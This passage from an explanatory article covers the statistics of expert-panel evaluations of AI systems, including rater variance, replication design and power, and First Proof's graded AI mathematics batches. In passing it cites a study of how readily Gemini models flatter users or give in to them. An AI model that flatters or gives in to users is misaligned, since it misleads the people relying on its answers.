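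For less dramatic results, Sim accepts that researchers may look at a pilot's effect for informal reassurance, but thinks they should not use it in a formal decision about the main study unless they combine it with other solid evidence. This seems right for expert panels too. Publishing the estimate with its interval does no harm, and others can later combine it with their own data.

### Two students, two evaluators and 12 trials

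A study from November 2026 shows that a small panel can reveal much more about procedure than about AI. *Large Language Models for Structured Critical Appraisal of Randomized Controlled Trials in Otolaryngology* (Olsson, 2026) compared medical students with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They used a standard checklist to assess the quality of 12 clinical trials in ear, nose and throat medicine. Two second-year students assessed every trial with and without GPT-4o, a month apart, and GPT-4o assessed every trial alone. Two specialists then scored the anonymised assessments in random order for correctness, accuracy of the written comments, completeness and overall quality.

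The specialists' guesses about AI use are useful for planning a larger study. They detected AI involvement in about 56% of the assessments that students wrote with GPT-4o and 58% of those that GPT-4o wrote alone. Interpreting these figures requires knowing how often they suspected AI in the students' unaided work. If that was also around 57%, they were guessing and the blinding worked, whereas a rate of 10% would mean that the blinding often failed. A larger study should therefore ask for a guess on every assessment, including those written without AI.

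The students said GPT-4o saved them time and helped them interpret results and identify limitations. A follow-up could time the work directly. The students completed both rounds, so the design is workable on this scale. However, a month may not be long enough to forget a trial they have studied closely.

The results are much weaker evidence on whether GPT-4o is as good as a medical student. The three conditions differed significantly in the accuracy of the written comments (p = 0.04), but no pairwise difference remained significant after correction for multiple testing. For correctness, completeness and overall quality, the p-values were between 0.60 and 0.93. These values don't show that the three conditions are equally good, because with 12 trials, a simple comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, even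 before any correction.

The reported statistics appear to come from an analysis that treats the 12 trials as the sample and the students and specialists as fixed. If so, the results apply only to these two students, as judged by these two specialists. Another pair of students might have done much better or worse without help. The 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from two raters runs from 0.45 to 32 times the estimate, so the study can't show how much ear, nose and throat specialists differ in their scoring. Olsson recommends only cautious investigation of GPT-4o as a teaching aid and calls for larger studies, and the evidence supports little more than that.

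### Reporting a three-rater result

Researchers can avoid most overclaiming by stating who the raters were, how many there were, and which population each interval describes. In the invented study, the following sentence would claim too much:

> Experts rated the AI's answers significantly higher than those of human professionals in 150 blind comparisons (p = 0.04).

The "experts" are three people, the "professionals" are one person, and the p-value treats the three specialists as fixed raters. The figure of 150 comparisons makes the evidence look broader than it is. A sentence that stays within the evidence is longer:

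> In a pilot, three specialists used a five-point scale to score answers to 50 client questions from one AI system and one human professional, without knowing who had written which answer. The AI's answers scored 0.3 points higher on average. The 95% interval for this difference was 0.02 to 0.58 for these three specialists and −0.7 to 1.3 for specialists in general. Two of the three favoured the AI and one favoured the human.

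## Designing an independent replication with a larger panel

The pilot did not settle whether specialists in general rate the AI's answers above those of human professionals. Its three specialists gave the AI an average lead of 0.3 points, but for specialists in general the lead could be anything from −0.7 to 1.3 points. Suppose a second team plans to answer the question with a replication, which is a new study that tests an earlier finding with fresh data.

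### Recruiting the raters

The team first has to decide which specialists the panel should represent. A workable definition might be everyone on the national register who has advised private clients for at least five years. The team can then draw eligible names at random from the register. It can draw a set number from each region and from large and small firms so that no group is left out by chance.

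If one in four accepts, a panel of 15 takes about 60 invitations. The 45 who refuse may think differently from the 15 who accept, perhaps because people who distrust AI are more likely to decline. The team can reduce refusals by paying the going rate. It can also compare the two groups on whatever the register records, such as age and type of firm, though this won't reveal a difference in attitudes.

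People outside the first team should do the recruiting, because the first team knows which colleagues are enthusiastic about AI and could unintentionally favour them. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of how readily Google's Gemini models flatter users or give in to them, used a panel much less independent than one drawn from colleagues. Five people rated 73 responses; one was the author and three were the author's relatives. They didn't know which model had written each response, but they weren't blind to the study's hypotheses. The author discloses all this, treats the ratings only as a consistency check, and calls for a replication with properly recruited raters.

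Even one outside rater can cast doubt on a panel's unanimous judgments. *One note in three* (2026) examines errors in the notes that AI scribes write about medical consultations. The researchers gave a set of items to a clinician who had no part in the study. Four were suspected errors that the study's panel had unanimously dismissed, and the clinician judged all four to be genuine and critical. One note described a rash typical of meningitis when the patient had a different kind of rash. The researchers attribute the disagreement to the strict instructions they had given the panel. They gave the clinician the same questions and rubric, word for word, so a change in wording can't explain it.

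### Questions, model versions and hidden checks

The replication needs new questions from the same source as the pilot's, because the pilot's 50 questions may have suited the AI by chance and the first team also used them to improve its rubric. The second team should use the first team's final rubric unchanged.

The replication should also test the same version of the AI, with the same settings. If the developer has released a better version since, that version can answer the same questions, and the team can analyse its answers separately. A team that tested only the new version and found a bigger lead couldn't tell whether the AI had improved or the new panel was more generous. If the developer has withdrawn the old version, the team can only have its raters score the saved answers from the pilot. Scoring a few dozen of those is worthwhile even if the old version is still available, because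 it helps to explain a failed replication.

The pilot had only one human professional, whose skill affected all 50 comparisons. In the replication, a different person can answer each question, so an unusually good or bad professional affects only one comparison.

The team can also mix in answers that it knows to be bad. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI scores for teaching videos, shows one way to plant errors. Twelve experts from universities in Taiwan rated the videos first without the AI's scores and then with them. The researchers had changed some of those scores by at least two points. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores. The researchers left out cases where the experts had no clear consensus, because missing an error shows little if competent people could disagree about whether it is an error.

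For the advice study, a specialist outside the panel could take eight sound answers, four by the AI and four by humans, and put one serious mistake in each, such as a wrong deadline. The main comparison would exclude these answers. If the 15 raters miss 20% of the planted mistakes and their misses are independent, about three raters will overlook each mistake. If instead 12 raters overlook each of two mistakes and nobody overlooks the other six, the overall rate is still 20%, but the panel has a shared blind spot and its effective number of raters is much smaller than 15. Eight mistakes are too few to grade individual raters, because someone who misses 20% of such mistakes will still catch all eight 17% of the time.

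### Crossed designs and overlapping batches

Radiologists have long run studies of this kind. When they compare two ways of reading scans, the result depends on which radiologists take part and which patients' scans they read. In a multi-reader, multi-case study, several radiologists therefore read scans of the same patients by both methods. In 1995 the statisticians Nancy Obuchowski and Howard Rockette published an analysis method that treats both the readers and the patients as samples.

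In its guidance on such studies for software that marks suspicious areas on scans, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes the fully crossed design, in which every radiologist reads every case, as the most powerful for a given number of cases. That suits radiology, where cases with a confirmed diagnosis can be scarce and a reading may take only minutes. In the advice study, questions are easy to find and the specialists' time is the main expense. The split-plot designs that Obuchowski has also studied, in which each group of radiologists reads only its own share of the cases, are closer to what an expert panel needs.

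With 15 raters and 80 questions, a crossed design takes 1,200 comparisons, or 80 per rater. The alternative is to randomly divide 120 questions into 15 batches of eight. The first rater judges batches 1 to 5, the second judges batches 2 to 6, and so on, with the last few raters returning to the earliest batches. Each rater then judges 40 questions and each question has five raters, for a total of 600 comparisons.

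With the standard deviations used earlier (0.3 for raters, 0.8 for questions and 1.0 for the residual), the variance of the AI's average lead in this design is

0.09/15 + 0.64/120 + 1.00/600 = 0.0060 + 0.0053 + 0.0017 = 0.0130,

so the standard error is 0.11 points. The crossed design has a standard error of 0.12, so the batches give slightly better precision for half the scoring. They also require 40 more human answers, which could cancel the saving if professionals charge a lot for them.

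The batches must overlap, because if no two raters shared a question, a rater who favours the AI would look the same as one whose questions happened to suit the AI. A good compromise is to split the main questions into batches but have all 15 raters judge the answers with planted mistakes. The ratings of those answers then form a small crossed study of the raters' errors.

### How many raters and questions

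Suppose specialists judge that the smallest lead worth detecting is 0.4 points. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the true lead must be about 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for significance and 0.84 for reaching significance four times out of five. The standard error can therefore be no more than 0.4/2.8, or about 0.14 points.

The table gives the power of several crossed designs to detect a true lead of 0.4 points. The standard deviations are still 0.8 for questions and 1.0 for the residual, and the power figures account for the variances being estimated from the data.

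| Rater standard deviation | Raters | Questions | Standard error | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | Unlimited | 0.17 | 27% |
| 0.3 | 12 | 60 | 0.14 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 15 | 80 | 0.12 | 90% |
| 0.6 | 15 | 80 | 0.18 | 56% |
| 0.6 | 30 | 100 | 0.14 | 82% |
| 0.84 | 55 | 100 | 0.14 | 81% |

Three raters give far too little power, however many questions they judge. Twelve raters and 60 questions are just enough if the rater standard deviation is 0.3, but 15 raters and 80 questions are safer. If three of the 15 raters drop out, the power is still 86%. The larger design also allows for the extra variation from using 80 professionals instead of one. If professionals' average quality has a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the standard deviation for questions rises from 0.8 to 0.89, and the power with all 15 raters is again 86%.

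The rater standard deviation matters most, and the pilot hardly narrows it down. The pilot estimated it at 0.4 points, with an interval that includes every value in the table. The cautious planning value from that estimate is 0.84. The team could recruit 15 specialists, estimate the standard deviation from their scores, and then decide whether it needs more. An estimate of 0.3 from 15 raters has a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.47, which is narrow enough to plan on. Someone who isn't involved in the decision should calculate the standard deviation and share only that number, so that the team can't stop recruiting because it likes the AI's lead so far.

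Detecting a smaller difference requires a larger study. To detect a lead of 0.2 points with 80% power, the team would need about 45 raters and 220 questions, even if the rater standard deviation is 0.3.

Expert prevalence, the share of all specialists who would pass a particular answer, needs a separate calculation. If that share is about half, the 95% interval from n specialists extends about 1.96 × √(0.25/n) to either side, which is 18 percentage points for 30 specialists and 10 points for 97. Each specialist has to read only that one answer. If this takes ten minutes, surveying 97 specialists takes about 16 hours of their time in total, although finding and persuading them may take longer than the scoring.

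### Fixing the analysis and publishing the scores

Before scoring starts, the team should preregister its plan by posting it publicly with a date. The plan should name the main outcome, the statistical model and the decision rule, and state what happens if a rater drops out or leaves scores blank. Otherwise the team could try several reasonable analyses and report the one it likes best. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (2024) recommends preregistration, more piloting and correcting errors after publication.

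The team should also publish the rubric and instructions. Mei and colleagues found guidelines for the raters in only about half of the papers they analysed. They list 20 details that would help others repeat an evaluation and expect most studies to report 15 or 16 of them.

Researchers should also publish each rater's scores, under a code instead of a name, so that readers can see how much the result depends on individual raters. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), four raters scored AI and human consultations on simulated cases. The AI's lead ranged from 0.64 points with one rater to 2.34 with another, and the AI stayed ahead whichever rater the researchers left out of the analysis.

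Leaving out raters one at a time shows that the result doesn't depend on a single member of the panel, but it doesn't show what a fifth rater would think. The researchers also report that the AI scored higher in 107 of 115 pairs, with a p-value below 10⁻²⁰, but that calculation treats pairs from the same rater as independent. The paper gives results for each rater, so readers can apply the methods for random raters instead. With four unanimous raters, these give a one-sided p-value of 0.06 and a lower bound of 47% on the share of raters who would favour the AI. Even the smallest of the four leads is large, so the finding may well hold up with other raters.

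### What counts as a successful replication

A replication usually counts as successful if its result is significant at the two-sided 5% level and has the same sign as the original, according to *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026). This criterion is simple, but small studies often fail it even if the effect is real. *Comparing the Results of Replications in Software Engineering* (2020) gives only about a 40% chance that two identical experiments of typical size, with about 35 participants, both reach significance, even for an effect of 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call large.

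Very large studies have the opposite problem. *The assessment of replication success based on relative effect size* (2020) points out that even a tiny positive effect can reach significance in a replication if the sample is big enough. With thousands of questions and hundreds of raters, a lead of 0.05 points could count as a successful replication of the pilot's lead of 0.3.

Some researchers ask instead whether the two estimates are compatible, meaning that chance could explain the difference between them. This test is too easy to pass when the original study was small. With the standard deviations above, the pilot's standard error for specialists in general is at least 0.22 points, and the replication's is 0.12. The standard error of the difference is √(0.22² + 0.12²), or 0.25 points, so any replication result between about −0.2 and 0.8 is compatible with the pilot, including one that puts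 the human professionals slightly ahead.

Simonsohn's "small telescopes" approach (2015) tests whether the original study was large enough to detect the effect that the replication found. It uses as a benchmark the effect that the original study would have had only a 33% chance of detecting. For the pilot, with its three specialists held fixed, this is a lead of about 0.21 points. If the replication's estimate is significantly below that in a one-sided test, the true effect is probably too small for the pilot to have detected reliably, and the pilot's significant result was poor evidence. The true lead could still be above zero.

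Simonsohn recommends 2.5 times as many observations as in the original study, which gives about an 80% chance of reaching this verdict if there is no effect. That rule is for studies with one sample of people. For the panel, 15 raters and 80 questions would give only about a 50% chance, because the replication also has to allow for differences between raters. With 25 raters and 200 questions, the chance would be about 80%.

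An equivalence test checks whether any difference between the AI and the professionals is too small to matter. The team sets a margin in advance, here 0.4 points in either direction, and concludes that the two are practically equivalent if the 90% confidence interval lies inside that margin. (The interval is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level.) With 15 raters and 80 questions, the interval extends 0.20 points to either side of the estimate. If the AI and the professionals are equally good, the test will show equivalence about 89% of the time.

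The criteria can give different verdicts on the same result, as the table shows for a standard error of 0.12.

| AI's lead in the replication | Significant in the AI's favour | Compatible with the pilot | Significantly below 0.21 | Equivalent within 0.4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 0.30 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 0.10 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| −0.05 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
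| −0.30 | No | No | Yes | No |

Other methods combine both studies in one measure. *A New Standard for the Analysis and Design of Replication Studies* (2018) proposes the sceptical p-value. This method first works out how sceptical someone would have to be to remain unconvinced by the original result, then tests whether the replication contradicts that sceptic. It penalises a replication whose effect is smaller than the original's. If the original result only just reaches significance, as the pilot's does with a p-value of 0.04, the replication effect would need to be nearly as large as the original effect.

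That seems too demanding for following up pilots, because promising pilots tend to overestimate effects. The pilot's result also isn't significant if its specialists are treated as random raters (p = 0.32). *Assessing replicability with the sceptical p-value* (2022) notes that a non-significant original can't be successfully replicated under the rule that both studies must be significant, so no replication of this pilot could succeed under that rule. The sceptical p-value does allow success in such cases, but only if the effect is larger in the replication than in the original.

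It makes more sense for the second team to analyse the replication on its own. The team could decide in advance to conclude that specialists favour the AI if the 95% interval lies above zero, that they favour the professionals if it lies below zero, and that the two are practically equivalent if the equivalence test succeeds. With a standard error of 0.12, the result is inconclusive only if one side's estimated lead is between 0.20 and 0.24 points. A significant lead would not show that the AI's true lead reaches the 0.4 points that specialists care about. That would require the whole interval to lie above 0.4, and so an estimate of at least about 0.65.

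### What a failed replication can mean

Suppose the new panel finds a lead of 0.05 points. The AI may be no better than the professionals, and the three specialists in the pilot may have been unusual. Or the AI may have a real lead that is smaller than the pilot suggested. If the true lead is 0.2 points, a replication with 15 raters and 80 questions will fail to reach significance about 64% of the time.

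The average may also hide a real division, with some specialists clearly favouring the AI and others the professionals. Each rater's scores would show this. The team could then look for a difference between the two groups, such as the kind of clients they advise, and test that explanation on new raters.

Having the new raters also score the saved answers from the pilot helps test other explanations. If they see a lead of 0.3 points on those answers but none on the new ones, the change in questions is a likely cause, or the developer may have changed the model without changing its name. If they see no lead on the old answers either, the difference probably lies in the panels or in how they used the rubric. This check is rough. Even if the 15 new specialists score the answers to all 50 old questions, the difference between the two panels has a standard error of about 0.21 points, so a gap of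 less than 0.4 could easily be due to chance.

A failed replication can be hard to explain, as researchers in language technology have learned from ReproHum, a large project in which many institutions repeat earlier human evaluations. Its organisers found that only 13% of the papers they considered had enough information and few enough obstacles for a repetition. They also found flaws in all but one of the experiments they selected, so they decided instead to standardise each experiment first and then repeat it twice. Comparing the two repetitions shows how much results vary when nobody has deliberately changed the procedure, which a single repetition can't show.

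In one of the failed replications, *ReproHum #0927-03*, Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser repeated an evaluation that compared how fluently a language model and several simpler systems continued a text, but could not reproduce the original results. Their participants were more inclined than the original ones to prefer one of the responses. The researchers had limited information about the original study and no access to its participant pool or individual responses, so they couldn't check whether a few participants had driven the original result. An anonymous table of each participant's scores would have let them check.

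### First Proof's second batch

The mathematicians behind First Proof similarly moved from an informal trial to an organised study between March and June 2026. In the February batch, participants ran their own AI systems, and the organisers did not formally grade the proofs (Johnson, 2026, *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*). For the new batch, the organisers ran every system themselves, with no human help and a 24-hour limit, and recruited 30 mathematicians as referees.

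Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Proof Second Batch* how they chose the ten problems. Contributors supplied unpublished results with proofs of at most eight pages, and each wrote down beforehand what was new about the proof and how hard the problem was. They also agreed not to work for AI companies until the end of September. A separate expert checked each human proof. Gilbert, who contributed a problem, writes in *First Proof, Second Proof* that there were about 20 candidates. The organisers tried them on public AI models and dropped two because an AI had found existing work from which each answer followed quickly.

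Contributors suggested experts in their own fields as referees, and three agreed to serve for each problem. They met at Harvard for two days in June and graded proofs labelled with random animal names. Each proof had two or three referees, who could ask one another mathematical questions but had to reach their own judgement. The four possible grades were essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject. The organisers then gave each proof one verdict, counting the top two grades as a pass, and published all the referees' reports.

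The line between minor and major revisions decided whether a proof passed, so the organisers gave referees a test for proofs with an error or gap. Revisions were minor if the referee was confident that a mathematician in the field could fix the error or gap, and saw no need to check the correction. Referees could not lower the grade of a correct and comprehensible proof for bad writing or missing citations. This rule mattered a great deal for the problem on paper Möbius bands, where three systems passed although they had closely followed a published proof without proper credit.

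| System | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | No proof | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | $117 |
| Momus | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing proof. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns that this is not a 70% score for any system, because different systems solved different problems.

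Some verdicts were close. Referees debated whether one of ProofCouncil's proofs deserved rejection or major revisions, because it relied on a supposedly known fact that nobody had proved, though they thought it was probably true. One referee placed a ChatGPT proof between the same two grades, either of which meant a proof failed. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that other proofs fell close to the pass mark, and gives ChatGPT's score as four to five and ProofCouncil's as six or seven.

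Technical errors left ProofCouncil without a result on one problem. Abouzaid and colleagues thought it would plausibly have solved that problem, since ChatGPT had solved it and ProofCouncil did at least as well as ChatGPT on all the others, but they left the result blank. That was better than guessing, but it would have been better still to set a rule for technical failures in advance.

Nature called this the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. It is strong evidence that AI can prove some research-level results, because several systems produced correct proofs without human help and independent experts checked them. It is much less informative about how often AI can do so. Six passes out of ten give a 95% Wilson interval from 31% to 83%, and even that assumes the problems were a random sample. The organisers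 chose them for balance between fields and screened out some that were easy for AI.

Ten problems are also too few to rank the best systems. ProofCouncil and ChatGPT had different outcomes on only three problems. ProofCouncil did better on two and lost the third because of technical errors.

Each problem had its own referees, so we cannot separate how severe the referees were from how difficult the problems were. Comparisons between systems on the same problem are fairer because the referees came from the same small group. The organisers could learn more about the referees by including the human proofs, and some proofs with planted mistakes, among the anonymous proofs they judge. If referees demanded major revisions to a human proof that another expert had approved, that would show how strict they were.

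In October, a new batch of ten problems again had 30 referees, who now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Wrong proofs could receive negative scores, which gave systems a reason to submit nothing when they were unsure. First Proof (2026) reported nine correct answers for ProofCouncil and seven for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) records that Anthropic's Siege submitted only five proofs, three of which passed.

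ProofCouncil's rise from six to nine probably reflects real progress, since it used stronger models in October, but the two scores alone are weak evidence of improvement. If its true success rate had been 75% both times, the scores would still have differed by at least three problems about 19% of the time. Because the problems and scoring rules also changed, *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the batches. To measure the improvement directly, the organisers could have run the June version of ProofCouncil on the October problems and mixed its proofs in with the others.
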